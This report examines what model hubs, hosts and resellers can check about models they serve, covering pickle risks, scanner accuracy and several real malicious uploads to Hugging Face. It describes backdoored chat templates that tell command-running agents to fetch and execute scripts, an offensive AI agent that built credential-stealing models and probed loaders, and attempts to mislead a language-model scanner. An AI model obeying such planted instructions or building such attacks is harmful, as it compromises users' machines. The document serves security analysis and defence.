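# What model hubs and cloud hosts can verify about the models they serve

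## What do hubs, hosts and resellers do, and what could they be asked to verify?

An intermediary is a firm that stands between the developer who trained a model and the people who use it. The best-known kind is the model hub, a website where people upload model files for others to download. Hugging Face runs the most widely used one. A cloud host rents out computers on which models run, and often lists ready-made models in a catalogue. An inference provider runs trained models (which is called inference) on its own machines and sells the answers through an API, a connection by which one program sends requests to another. A reseller sells access to a model that somebody else runs, and a router is a reseller that chooses among several providers.

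Intermediaries matter most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine what a model computes. Anyone with a large enough computer can then run the model, alter it, and distribute the altered copy under the old name or a new one. The developer cannot track all these copies. Someone who gets a copy after it has changed hands several times relies on the firm that supplied it for nearly everything they believe about it, so governments, customers and safety researchers increasingly want these firms to check the models they supply.

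### Few firms, many uploaders

Asking hubs to verify models is attractive mainly because there are few hubs and far too many users to supervise one by one. Hugging Face has more than 18 million users, more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, and over 200,000 companies use the site, according to Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026). *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) listed about a dozen sites that let outsiders upload models as of November 2023, and called Hugging Face a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy.

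In 2022 the machine-learning researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher took GPT-J, a freely available language model, and trained it further on more than 130 million posts from the "politically incorrect" board of the forum 4chan. He deployed the model on the same board, where it posted more than 30,000 times, and uploaded it to Hugging Face as GPT-4chan. Hugging Face had no content policy that covered such a case. Three days after the upload, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, suggested the model might stay if Kilcher added disclaimers and switched off the one-click demonstration. The staff eventually blocked access completely.

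One company could close the main source of a model on its own, faster than any rule aimed at individual users could have. But Kilcher had already explained what he had made and what he had trained it on in a nineteen-minute video, so Hugging Face did not have to discover anything. If he had uploaded the same files under a dull name with a dull description, the company would have had a much harder time recognizing the model. A hub acting as a checkpoint has to be able to recognize such a model without the uploader's help.

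The hub also has to solve this problem at scale. Gorwa and Veale counted more than 300,000 model repositories on Hugging Face in August 2023. The total is now about 3 million, a tenfold increase in three years, or roughly 2,400 models a day. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each model would need 500,000 hours, or roughly 250 working years. Checks that cover the whole hub therefore have to be automated, and people can review only a selection. A model refused by one hub can also still be published elsewhere. The marketplaces that Gorwa and Veale listed include a peer-to-peer system with no content policy and no known home jurisdiction.

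Hugging Face, the biggest hub, may soon change owners. On September 3, 2026, Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. The deal has not closed. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on December 4 that regulators had yet to clear the purchase and that the companies still aimed to complete it in the first half of 2027. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) relays from Reuters that the US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI".

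Huang has promised that the hub will stay open to every model builder and that nobody will need Nvidia chips to use it. He also describes Nvidia as the largest contributor of open models and data to the hub, with more than 500 models of its own. If the purchase goes through, the hub will be vetting uploads from its parent company and its parent's competitors. That matters little for an automatic scan that treats every file alike, but much more where staff have to judge what a model may do.

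### From the developer to the reseller

An example in Hugging Face's documentation is a chat model with about eight billion weights, which take up 16,060,522,496 bytes across four files, or about two bytes per weight. The developer has those files and everything that went into them, including the training data, logs, test results and failed versions. When the developer uploads the model to a hub, the hub receives only the files and some accompanying text.

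The hub now holds the files. It can open them, scan them, compare them with other files and, if it pays for the computing, run them. It does not see the training. Gorwa and Veale point out that a marketplace's operators may be unable to see the data behind a model, so problems in the model may be discovered only when many people are already using it. After a download, the hub cannot see what happens to that copy, including what the user changes or what anybody asks the model.

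Next a cloud host copies the model into its catalogue. The host has the files too, and it owns the machines that will run the model. A running model is a process, which is a program in a computer's memory, with the weights loaded, that takes in text and gives out text. The host may set up that process itself for a catalogue model. If a customer instead rents bare machines and brings their own model, the host may know little beyond how much computing the customer uses. Hubs and clouds are closely connected in practice. Gorwa and Veale note that Hugging Face connects its repositories directly to services such as Amazon SageMaker, Amazon's platform for building and running models.

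An inference provider has access to the model's files, the running process and the text passing through it. After the developer, it is in the best position to know what is running, since it chose the software and the settings. It may also have quantized the model, storing the weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run, which can change the answers. Its customers see only the text they get back and a label with a model's name.

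The reseller is one of those customers. It sees only the text going in and out, and it passes on a label it received from somebody else. A router has a small advantage because it can send the same question to several providers and compare the replies, but it still cannot inspect the weights behind any of them.

Real companies take on more than one of these roles. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* that Hugging Face earns most of its money from cloud services, selling private versions of its hub and running customers' models on managed machines. When someone downloads a model for free, Hugging Face holds only the files, but for a paying customer it may be running the model. What a firm could verify depends on what it holds in a particular transaction, which is hard to infer from its usual business.

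### What a model repository contains

A repository is the folder where a hub keeps one model, with a history of every change. *Hugging Face Model Repositories*, by the developer Wu (2026), describes a typical one. The weights take up nearly all the space and are usually split across several numbered files, with an index that lists which file holds each block of weights. A configuration file gives the model's dimensions, such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. The tokenizer files define how text is turned into tokens, the numbered fragments that the model works on. A generation settings file holds defaults for producing text, such as how much randomness to allow and which token means stop.

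A chat model also has a chat template, a small script that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads, marking where the user's words end and the reply should begin. The template has a lot of influence because every conversation passes through it. The README file serves as the model card, in which the uploader describes the model's origin, training, tests, limits and licence.

Wu's main point is that the folder often doesn't contain a full description of the model. For a familiar design such as Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, the configuration file only names the design. The instructions for computing with the weights are in separate software on the user's machine, commonly Hugging Face's Transformers library. If the library doesn't support the design, the uploader can add Python files to the repository. A user who loads the model with the setting `trust_remote_code=True`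 downloads that code and runs it.

Many inference providers run models on faster software instead of the uploader's code or the Transformers library. This software has its own version of each supported design, and Wu lists what it has to get right, including the names and shapes of the blocks of numbers, the layout of the attention mechanism (the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones) and the quantization format. Porting an unusual model correctly often means rewriting it by hand and then comparing the two versions' numerical outputs. Two honest companies can therefore start from identical weights and serve models that behave differently.

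A hub could easily check whether an upload has the number of weights its configuration implies, and reject it if not. Wu's sample configuration, for example, has 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000. Anyone who knows the Llama design can calculate from the full settings that the model should have about 5.9 billion weights. But the check would not distinguish a model from a retrained version of it, because retraining normally leaves those settings unchanged.

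A hub can also verify which version of a model it is serving. Hugging Face lets users request a model by branch, tag or commit hash. A branch or tag is a name that the uploader can later point at different files. A commit hash is computed from the contents, so a user who requests a particular hash next year will get either the same files or an error.

### File formats

The format of a model's weights affects what a check can find. Pickle, Python's general format for saving objects, was long the usual choice, and a pickle file can run code when someone loads it. Hugging Face warns in its documentation that files ending in .bin, .pth or .ckpt may be pickles.

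Hugging Face created the safetensors format to remove that danger, as it explains in *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). A safetensors file has a plain-text JSON header giving the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves, with no place for a program. The format also loads faster because software can read the weights directly from the file, according to *Choosing the right format for your AI model*, a guide on a Google developer forum. In April 2026 the project moved to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. The Linux Foundation's announcement, *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project*, quotes one supporter who called it "a de facto standard" for distributing open weights.

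GGUF came out of llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, according to ngxson's *Common AI Model Formats*. A GGUF file contains the weights, which are often quantized, along with the tokenizer and chat template, whereas safetensors holds little besides weights. People usually make a GGUF file by converting a safetensors release, and they may have no connection with the developer. *Choose a model that fits*, a programming course, treats each conversion as a new build and advises recording the original model, the converter's version, the quantization method and a hash of the result. Two GGUF files with similar names can produce different answers to the same prompt. A fourth format, ONNX, stores the sequence of operations along with the weights and so comes closer to a complete description, but Wu warns that there is no generally reliable way to convert an arbitrary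 custom model into a correct and efficient ONNX version.

### Six claims about a model

When a user takes a model from an intermediary, six claims are usually in play, whether or not anybody has stated them.

1. The file is safe to load. Opening it will not run hostile code on the user's computer. The evidence is in the files, so a hub or a host can look for it.
2. It comes from the named publisher. An account bearing a company's name need not belong to the company, and something has to tie these particular files to that organisation.
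3. It descends from the named base model. Developers make many models by retraining or merging older ones, and this claim concerns provenance: who made the model, from what, and what anyone has changed since. Weights can carry traces of their parentage. The full history is in records that stay with the developer.
4. Its documentation is true. A model card describes training data, test scores and licence terms, and much of that concerns past events which left no clear mark on the files.
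5. It behaves acceptably. Somebody has to run the model to find out, and also has to decide what counts as acceptable. A backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, can stay hidden through any test that happens to miss the trigger.
6. The model being served is the one named. This claim concerns a running process, so inspecting the files on a hub cannot settle it.

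None of the six guarantees another. A file that is safe to load can contain a model that gives dangerous advice, and a genuine publisher can write a misleading model card. For example, *Choose a model that fits* notes that safetensors removes the risk of code running when the weights load, but users still have to verify the publisher.

The last claim, that the provider is serving the named model, is also vague. Engineers would disagree about whether it still holds if the provider quantizes the weights or uses its own version of the chat template, and a contract that gives only the model's name doesn't settle the question. To make the claim testable, the parties would have to agree on a repository version, a numerical precision, a chat template, and how much difference in the output is acceptable.

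A firm can support a claim about a model in more than one way, and people who talk about "verified" models tend to confuse them. The firm can check the claim itself, as when a hub computes a file's hash or scans the file for code. It then doesn't have to take anyone's word, and the result is as reliable as the method.

A hub, host or reseller can rely on proof from another party. A publisher might sign its files with a secret key, or a chip might produce an attestation, a signed statement about which software and data it has loaded. The firm has to confirm that the signature is valid and that the key belongs to the right party. A valid signature on a model shows that the key's holder approved those exact bytes, but not that the holder described the model honestly.

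A hub can also record what somebody told it, and most of a model card is this kind of record. *Ch 6 — Files & Versions*, a teaching page about Hugging Face, distinguishes the model card, which describes what a model does, from the list of files, where readers can confirm its size and format. The description in the card is what the uploader wrote about the model. Recording it still establishes who made a statement and when, so a hub, a customer or a court can hold the uploader to it later.

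A web page may show the results of all three side by side. The hub measured the file size, the signature may have been made with a publisher's key, and the uploader typed in the name of the base model. That name would look the same if the hub had compared the weights, so a reader can't tell from it whether the hub checked.

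## Can a hub tell whether a model file is safe to load?

A hub can check this claim better than it can check the other five, because the code that runs when a model loads usually comes from files the hub holds. Hugging Face scans every upload and shows the result as a label. Most of the scanning concerns pickle, a Python file format that can run code when someone opens the file.

### How opening a pickle file runs code

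A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding a Python object. Python carries them out in order, using a stack, a pile of values that each instruction adds to or takes from. Most instructions do something simple, such as putting a number or a piece of text on the stack, or gathering the top few items into a list. When Python reaches the stop instruction, it returns whatever is on top.

A model also contains objects that numbers and text can't describe, such as layers whose behaviour the PyTorch library defines. To rebuild a layer, Python has to fetch its class (the template for that kind of object) and run it. Pickle therefore has an import instruction, which fetches a function or class by name and puts it on the pile. It also has a call instruction, which takes a function and its arguments off the pile, runs the function, and puts the result back.

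Hugging Face's documentation page *Pickle Scanning* traces the danger to two instructions, one that imports a function and one that calls it. The import instruction accepts the name of nearly any function on the user's computer, including many unrelated to models. A pickle file can't define a new function, but it can import Python's built-in function for running text as a program and supply the text. That code runs while the model is loading, before the user has anything to inspect. Harmless files use the same two instructions to rebuild their layers, so this isn't a bug that can be fixed.

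*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a third kind of instruction, which alters an existing object. An attacker can use it to change a table that Python reads later, so that a harmless-looking import fetches something else.

### Reading the file without running it

A scanner can list a pickle file's instructions without running them, and Python includes a module for this. Hugging Face uses the module to extract the name of everything a file would import, and displays those names next to the file. The scanner then needs rules for which imports are dangerous.

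A scanner can check a model file against a denylist, a list of functions known to be dangerous. It flags a file that imports any of them and passes everything else, so it misses any dangerous function that isn't on the list. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* quotes Zanki, a researcher at the security firm ReversingLabs, who wrote that such lists are "not scalable or adaptable as known threats morph".

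An allowlist instead names the functions known to be harmless, and the scanner flags any file that imports anything else. It can catch previously unseen attacks, but it also flags every harmless model that uses an unlisted function. The security company Trail of Bits makes a scanner of this kind, Fickling. Trail of Bits complained in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) that people downloading from Hugging Face have "little to no protection" against malicious files. But Fickling's default list permits only a few basic Python functions. When Qin and colleagues ran Fickling on harmless models, it flagged 99.6% of those it could read.

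A developer can also build an allowlist into the software that loads the model, so that the software refuses a suspect file instead of warning about it. PyTorch offers such a restricted loader. A research version called PickleBall refused 51 of 252 harmless models in its own evaluation, 36 of them from YOLO, a popular family of object-detection models.

Lists of permitted or forbidden names have trouble with files like the YOLO models. These import `getattr`, a standard Python function that fetches a named part of an object, and use it to find part of their own detection layer. An attacker could use the same function to reach something dangerous, so a list will be wrong about some files whether it permits `getattr` or forbids it.

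A scanner also has to find the instructions. Machine-learning libraries often pack a pickle file inside an archive such as a ZIP, and a scanner that unpacks the archive differently from the library may miss the instructions the library will run. Qin and colleagues tried three scanners on seven published examples of this trick, and none of the scanners could scan any of the examples.

### Five scanners and one label

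According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub scans every file in a repository each time the uploader commits a change. Its pages now combine verdicts from five sources.

ClamAV is an open-source antivirus program maintained by Cisco. Hugging Face warned in older documentation that it didn't cover pickle attacks, but Cisco has since updated it to look for hostile code in pickle-type files and uses it to scan every public file on the hub. PickleScan, which Hugging Face developed, compares a file's imports with a denylist and an allowlist. Guardian, from the security company Protect AI, checks files in Hugging Face's public repositories against a catalogue of known threats specific to each file format.

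The software company JFrog supplies a scanner that first looks for code that would run during loading, then analyses whether that code does anything malicious. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* explains that JFrog designed it to reduce false positives, because code inside a model file is often harmless. In October 2025 the hub added results from VirusTotal, a service that collects malware reports. VirusTotal (2025) names picklescan among the tools it draws on, so its results partly repeat those the hub already had.

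Hugging Face gives each file the most severe verdict that any scanner returns. If any file is rated unsafe, visitors see a warning on the whole repository. A file with no badge may be waiting for a scan, in the middle of one, or affected by a scan error, and the visitor can't tell which. Hugging Face says that its pickle scan is "not 100% foolproof" and leaves the final decision to the user. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* reports that some models the hub marks "Dangerous" are harmless and that the hub fails to mark some malicious ones.

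### Test attacks on the hub

In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) tested the scanners on working attacks. They started with two formats that describe a model in JSON, a plain-text data format, and are advertised as protecting against hostile code. One belongs to Keras, a library for building neural networks. The other is Skops, which Hugging Face introduced in 2022 for scikit-learn models. The researchers found six flaws in the two libraries, each of which let a model file run code as it loaded.

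Several weeks after the flaws became public, the researchers uploaded a test file for each one, with Hugging Face's permission. Each file would open a command shell on the victim's computer, and the researchers did not try to disguise it. For comparison, they also uploaded Keras models with and without a Lambda layer, which lets a model include custom Python code. Some of the Lambda layers opened a shell and others did nothing.

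For all eleven files, ClamAV reported "No issue" and PickleScan reported "not a pickle". The other two scanners' results and the hub's final labels are below.

| Uploaded file | Harmful? | Protect AI | JFrog | Hub's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras, unsafe import | Yes | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Keras, misuse of the library's own functions | Yes | Suspicious | Stuck in queue | None |
| Keras, hostile Lambda layer, older format | Yes | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
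| Keras, hostile Lambda layer, newer format | Yes | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Skops, two different flaws (2 files) | Yes | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Pickle file with a Skops name | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras, Lambda layer that does nothing (2 files) | No | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras, no Lambda layer (2 files) | No | No issue | No issue | Safe |

The hub's label was right for six files, wrong for four and missing for one. The worst result was for the two Skops files. None of the scanners supported the format, so nobody had checked the files for this kind of attack, but the hub labelled them "Safe" when "Not scanned" would have been accurate. JFrog's documentation now lists nine model types it can scan, and Skops isn't among them.

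Scanners made the opposite mistake on the two harmless Lambda files. JFrog reported malicious code in layers that did nothing. Protect AI called the harmless layers suspicious but passed the shell-opening layer in the newer Keras format.

Protect AI did catch the first Keras attack, which JFrog missed, so the most-severe rule helped there. But Protect AI had added a check for that kind of threat after the flaw became public, so the result shows that it could recognize a published attack. PickleScan missed the disguised pickle because it went by the file's extension. When the researchers uploaded the same file under other names, PickleScan recognized it under some of them.

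The eleven files were chosen to probe weak spots, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate for the whole hub. But they show that "Safe" can mean either that a scanner checked the file and found nothing or that no scanner could check it.

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed practitioners, without telling them the survey was about security. Of 62 respondents, 53 had loaded or shared models, and 39 of those said that using a hub with scanners, such as Hugging Face, would make them more comfortable loading a shared model.

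The wording of a setting had a similar effect. Respondents saw two Keras scripts that differed only in whether an option called `safe_mode` was on. Average comfort rose from 4.5 out of 10 with the option off to 7.8 with it on, and the number of respondents worried about hostile code fell from 44 to 8. Google's security team, which handles reports about Keras, had told the researchers that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary". The researchers recruited their small sample through social media and their own contacts. Still, people reassured by a hub's scans would presumably have felt safer about the two Skops attacks too.

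### The labels on popular models

Qin and colleagues studied ordinary uploads by collecting the 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. Of these, 929 (9.3%) still contained pickle files, 9,544 in all. OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM were among the publishers of these files, and the most popular file had 7.2 million downloads a month.

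The researchers began with 10,125 files whose extensions suggested they were pickle files. Hugging Face had marked 5,840 of them safe, 2,998 caution and 21 unsafe. The remaining 1,266 had no valid scan result. The researchers checked those themselves and found that 685 were pickle files, 580 were not, and one was inaccessible. About 7% of the pickle files in popular new repositories therefore had no valid scan result from the hub, including one from IBM with 2.6 million monthly downloads.

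They then read the instructions in all 21 "unsafe" files and found nothing malicious, so every "unsafe" label in the sample was a false positive. Most of the files were YOLO models that used `getattr` in the ordinary way. The label could still be right about other files, since Hugging Face may have removed hostile files before the researchers arrived, and attackers' repositories may seldom reach 1,000 downloads a month. But a user who saw the label on a popular model would have learned nothing from it. A third of the scanned files carried the "caution" label, which is probably enough for people to start ignoring it.

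The researchers had inspected the 21 files and the 685 unscanned ones and judged all 706 pickle files harmless. PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of them, or a quarter.

The researchers tried to do better with DITTO, which examines what a file does with a function after importing it. DITTO lets the machine-learning library open the file as usual, then takes over just before the pickle instructions would run and works through them itself. When an instruction would import or call something outside PyTorch's list of safe functions, DITTO records the import or call without carrying it out. It discards the routine steps, about 87% of the total on average, and gives the rest to a language model, which judges whether the file is rebuilding a model or attacking the computer.

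The researchers compared it with three existing scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. Each scanner's error rates count only the files it could read.

| Scanner | Files read, of 1,051 | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% |
| ModelScan | 833 | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| Fickling | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% |

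DITTO's figures are impressive, but its designers also built the benchmark, and 715 of the files came from the same study of other scanners' failures that shaped the design. DITTO missed none of 92 attacks, but its true miss rate could still be about 3%, even if future attacks resemble the ones in the collection.

The language model is another weak point. When the researchers replaced their default, a DeepSeek model, with the small GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, though most of those were demonstrations that did no damage. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no mistakes. In three runs with the default model it raised 20 false alarms. In seven of them, the model's written reasoning described a harmless file, but its verdict was malicious. An attacker could also plant text in the file to mislead the model. The one such attempt that the researchers report failed, but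 a single attempt is weak evidence that DITTO can resist them.

ModelScan has a low false-alarm rate, but it often gives no answer. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) tested three scanners on specially constructed pickle and PyTorch files. ModelScan was right every time it reached a decision, but it decided only 67 of 135 cases and left 48 of the 70 malicious ones unresolved. ModelAudit caught all 70 but also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless cases. Flagging a file if any one of the scanners did gave exactly the same results as ModelAudit alone. Under Hugging Face's most-severe rule, too, adding a scanner can raise a file's warning level but never lower it, so other scanners can't correct a false alarm.

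### Rare attacks and false alarms

Malicious files are so rare that even a scanner with a low false-alarm rate can flag more safe files than malicious ones. Düzgün (2026) scanned every public model repository on Hugging Face in November 2026 and found five malicious models, all in the GGUF format (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*). According to Faisal (2026), the scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories (*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*).

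Suppose each of those repositories is a single file, five are malicious, and a scanner has DITTO's error rates, missing no attacks and wrongly flagging 0.7% of harmless files.

- Harmless files: 226,310 − 5 = 226,305
- False alarms: 226,305 × 0.007 ≈ 1,584
- Share of alarms that are real: 5 ÷ (5 + 1,584) ≈ 0.3%

The rates are borrowed for illustration. DITTO reads pickle files, not GGUF, and the figure of five is what one researcher's tool detected, so it may be too low. If the true number were fifty, about 3% of the alarms would be real.

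This is manageable for the hub, whose staff could check every alarm in about 265 hours at ten minutes each. At PickleScan's false-alarm rate of 28.7%, they would face some 65,000 alarms and nearly 11,000 hours of work, so lowering the rate to 0.7% makes the list short enough for people to check. It would still be a mistake to delete flagged files automatically or to show users the raw alarm as if it were a finding, because most alarms would be false. For half of them to be real, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one harmless file in 45,000.

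The same arithmetic makes a correct "Safe" label less impressive, because a hub that labeled all these files safe without scanning them would be right 99.998% of the time.

Published counts from the hub also show far more flagged models than known malicious ones. According to Digregorio and colleagues, Protect AI had reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models by April 2025. Researchers who monitored the hub for three months found 91 malicious models. The two counts cover different periods and use different methods, so their ratio isn't an error rate, but most of the 51,700 models probably weren't malicious.

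### Safer formats and the code around them

The surest way to deal with pickle's import and call instructions is to use a format that has none, such as safetensors, so that a scanner has no functions to judge. The safetensors loader also rejects a file if the blocks it declares don't fill the file exactly. GGUF is less strict. Düzgün explains that programs that run GGUF models ignore anything after the last block, so an attacker can append a whole program there. The appended program does nothing during loading, but something else could later extract it from the file on the user's disk.

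Chat models in both formats still come with a chat template. The common C++ programs for running GGUF models process the template in a restricted engine, which keeps it from reaching the operating system directly. The template can still add text to the conversation that the user never sees, which matters if the model controls an agent that can run commands. No file format protects against a backdoor trained into the weights.

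Formats that store a complete model as text are less safe than they look. Keras and Skops both use JSON, which can't run anything itself, but their JSON names the functions and classes that the library should fetch to rebuild the model, just as pickle's import instruction does. The flaws that Digregorio and colleagues found were mostly gaps in the checks on those names. A member of Google's security team told them, "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code—models are code." The ONNX format reduces the risk by restricting a model to a fixed set of mathematical operations, but it can't store models that need anything else.

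A file that contains only weights avoids the problem, but an unusual model often also needs Python files from the same repository, and an attacker can put malicious code in those without changing the weights. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (May 2026) described a repository whose malware was in a loading script stored alongside the weights.

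Hugging Face's libraries are supposed to run such files only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. In 2026 researchers found two groups of flaws that got around the setting.

The first flaw was in the Transformers library, which copied values from a model's configuration file into its own internal settings without checking whether a stranger should be able to change them. Underhill (2026), in *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution*, reports that a hostile configuration file could make the library download Python code from another repository and run it, even with `trust_remote_code=False`. The attack worked only on computers with an optional package for faster processing, which is common on machines with graphics chips. People had downloaded the vulnerable versions about 232 million times before Hugging Face released a fix, although that figure includes repeat downloads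 and computers without the package.

The second group was in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generation models, which has about seven million downloads a month. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) showed that a malicious repository could run code on any machine that loaded it with a vulnerable version of the library. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that the library checked for custom code at one point and loaded the code at another. It could therefore load something other than what it had checked, and in one case it skipped the check altogether. Hugging Face received the first reports on March 19 and on May 1 released a corrected version that runs the check at the point where the code loads. The researchers also reported a similar flaw in Transformers, and Hugging Face has acknowledged it.

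In the Transformers case, the weights could have been in safetensors and passed every scan, because the hostile code was in a different repository and the only thing wrong with the model was a line of configuration. A hub can search for such a trick once researchers have described it. But whether a repository is safe to load also depends on which version of the library the user has installed, and the hub can't determine that from the files. People are slow to upgrade. Digregorio and colleagues found that after Keras released a version with critical security fixes, versions from 2023 still got far more downloads than most newer ones.

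## Which malicious uploads got past the hubs, and how were they found?

Researchers' test files show what a scanner can miss, while four published cases give some idea of what attackers actually upload. ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face in January 2025. In the autumn of 2026, another security firm, Pluto Security, reported 31 counterfeit models, and JFrog traced two credential-stealing models to an AI agent. Düzgün's scan of the whole hub, published as Malspark, found five more malicious models.

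| Found by | Malicious models | What the attacker abused | Time online | Downloads | Hugging Face's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReversingLabs, January 2025 | 2 | Pickle files | Unknown | Unknown | Removed both within 24 hours of the report |
| Pluto Security, October 2026 | 31 | Custom Python code | Campaign began in September | Over 32,000 | Removed accounts after complaints, but one copy stayed up |
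| JFrog, November 2026 | 2 | Custom Python code, pickle files, chat template | Under a day | Unknown | Disabled the account's 13 repositories the same day |
| Düzgün, November 2026 | 5 | Chat templates, space after the weights | Four to seven days | 2,428 by November 27 | Disabled all five by November 28 |

### Broken pickle files

The two models that ReversingLabs found would have given an attacker remote control of any computer that loaded them. The uploader hadn't tried to imitate a popular model, and one repository's name was mostly a long string of zeros. CyberScoop quotes Zanki as saying the pair looked "more like a proof-of-concept model" than an active attack.

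PickleScan flagged neither file. The uploader had compressed the files in an unusual way, which probably kept the scanner from reading them. The compression also kept PyTorch from loading them normally, so a victim would have had to unpack them first.

The pickle instructions inside were also broken partway through. PickleScan checked that a file was valid before searching it for dangerous functions, and stopped at the error. Python doesn't check this first, so the hostile code at the start would have run before Python reached the error. ReversingLabs confirmed this with two harmless test files that differed by a single byte. PickleScan warned about the intact file but returned only an error for the broken one, and both files ran their code when loaded.

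ReversingLabs' own scanner had flagged the models because they could start new processes and open network connections. The firm reported them on January 20, and Hugging Face changed PickleScan to look for threats in broken files too.

### Models with no weights

The two campaigns that Pluto and JFrog reported relied mainly on custom Python files, which run once a user allows them, so the attackers didn't need to exploit a software flaw. Loading a model from hubs other than Hugging Face, including ModelScope and OpenCSG, can also run untrusted code, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel et al., 2026).

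Pluto's attacker offered what looked like small test versions of Qwen2, a family of open-weight language models. The targets were people who run models on servers with graphics chips, according to *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026). The Python code installed a program that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker, and some versions also let the attacker control the machine remotely. The most popular repository, qwen2-tiny, contained no model but had 28,412 downloads by October 28. The Protect AI and JFrog scanners looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and neither detected what the Python code did.

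Pluto found the first wave because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. After complaints, Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the related accounts. Within days, another 19 repositories appeared. The attacker later published a version that could break out of a container, the isolated environment in which many servers run models, and take over the server.

JFrog's case took less than a day. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that a new account published a fake Llama model on November 24. The model's code collected passwords and access keys from the computer that loaded it and posted them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the uploader's machine and published the uploader's secrets.

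The leaked data showed that the uploader was ARTEX, an AI agent for offensive hacking that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 through a reseller. Two weeks earlier, *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates* (Ofonagoro, 2026) had described how criminals were abusing such agents. JFrog couldn't identify the person directing this one.

The first model carried its attack in custom Python code, in two pickle files and in the chat template. Current versions of PyTorch and the Transformers library block the pickle and template attacks by default. The agent then uploaded nine malformed repositories to see how a loader handled them. Five hours after the first model appeared, the same account published a second model under a new account name. This one had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning on it. JFrog found no sign that either model had stolen anything from a real victim. But blocking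 by name is much less useful against an agent that can test an attack, rename its account and try again within hours.

*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) reports a similar fake from March. It stayed up for three days and had 108 downloads, and every scanner either returned "No issue" or had not finished. The supposed model was a single 10.2-kilobyte file, which could hold about 5,000 weights at two bytes each. Even a small language model usually has hundreds of millions.

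A hub could have caught this fake, qwen2-tiny and JFrog's second model without analysing any code, by comparing the number of weights in each repository with the number its configuration implies. Some harmless repositories, including unfinished uploads, would also fail this check, so a mismatch would be a reason to inspect a repository rather than delete it. An attacker could pass the check by copying in a real model's weights, which are free. All five models Düzgün found came with working weights.

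### Poisoned chat templates

An attacker who edits a chat template can give the model instructions that the user never sees. The template can also check each message for a chosen phrase and add the instructions only when the phrase appears. This creates a backdoor without changing the weights, so comparing them with the original model's weights would not reveal it.

Researchers had described the method before anyone reported it in a real attack. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* presented it in July 2025 and warned that a repository could display a clean template online while the download contained a different one. Düzgün also cites a 2026 study in which Fogel and colleagues measured the attack on 18 models and four inference engines, the programs that run models. The study covered templates that stay dormant until a trigger phrase appears and others that hijack an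 AI agent's use of its tools.

The November 26 scan found two accounts, timdedid and Mir2k, using such templates. Both advertised "uncensored" or "abliterated" models, which have been altered after release so that they no longer refuse requests. The label alone isn't much of a warning sign, because such models are common. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 of them on the hub in July. But the original developer usually has nothing to do with them, so anyone who wants one has to trust a stranger's files.

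The timdedid account uploaded three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model on November 21 and 22. When a user's message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction for any agent able to run commands to download a script and run it out of sight. This could work only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

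ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) says the account Mir2k created 14 repositories on November 22. It left 12 of them empty and named them after models that people expected developers to release. It uploaded two working models, on November 22 and 24, with clean templates and a Windows program hidden after the weights in each file.

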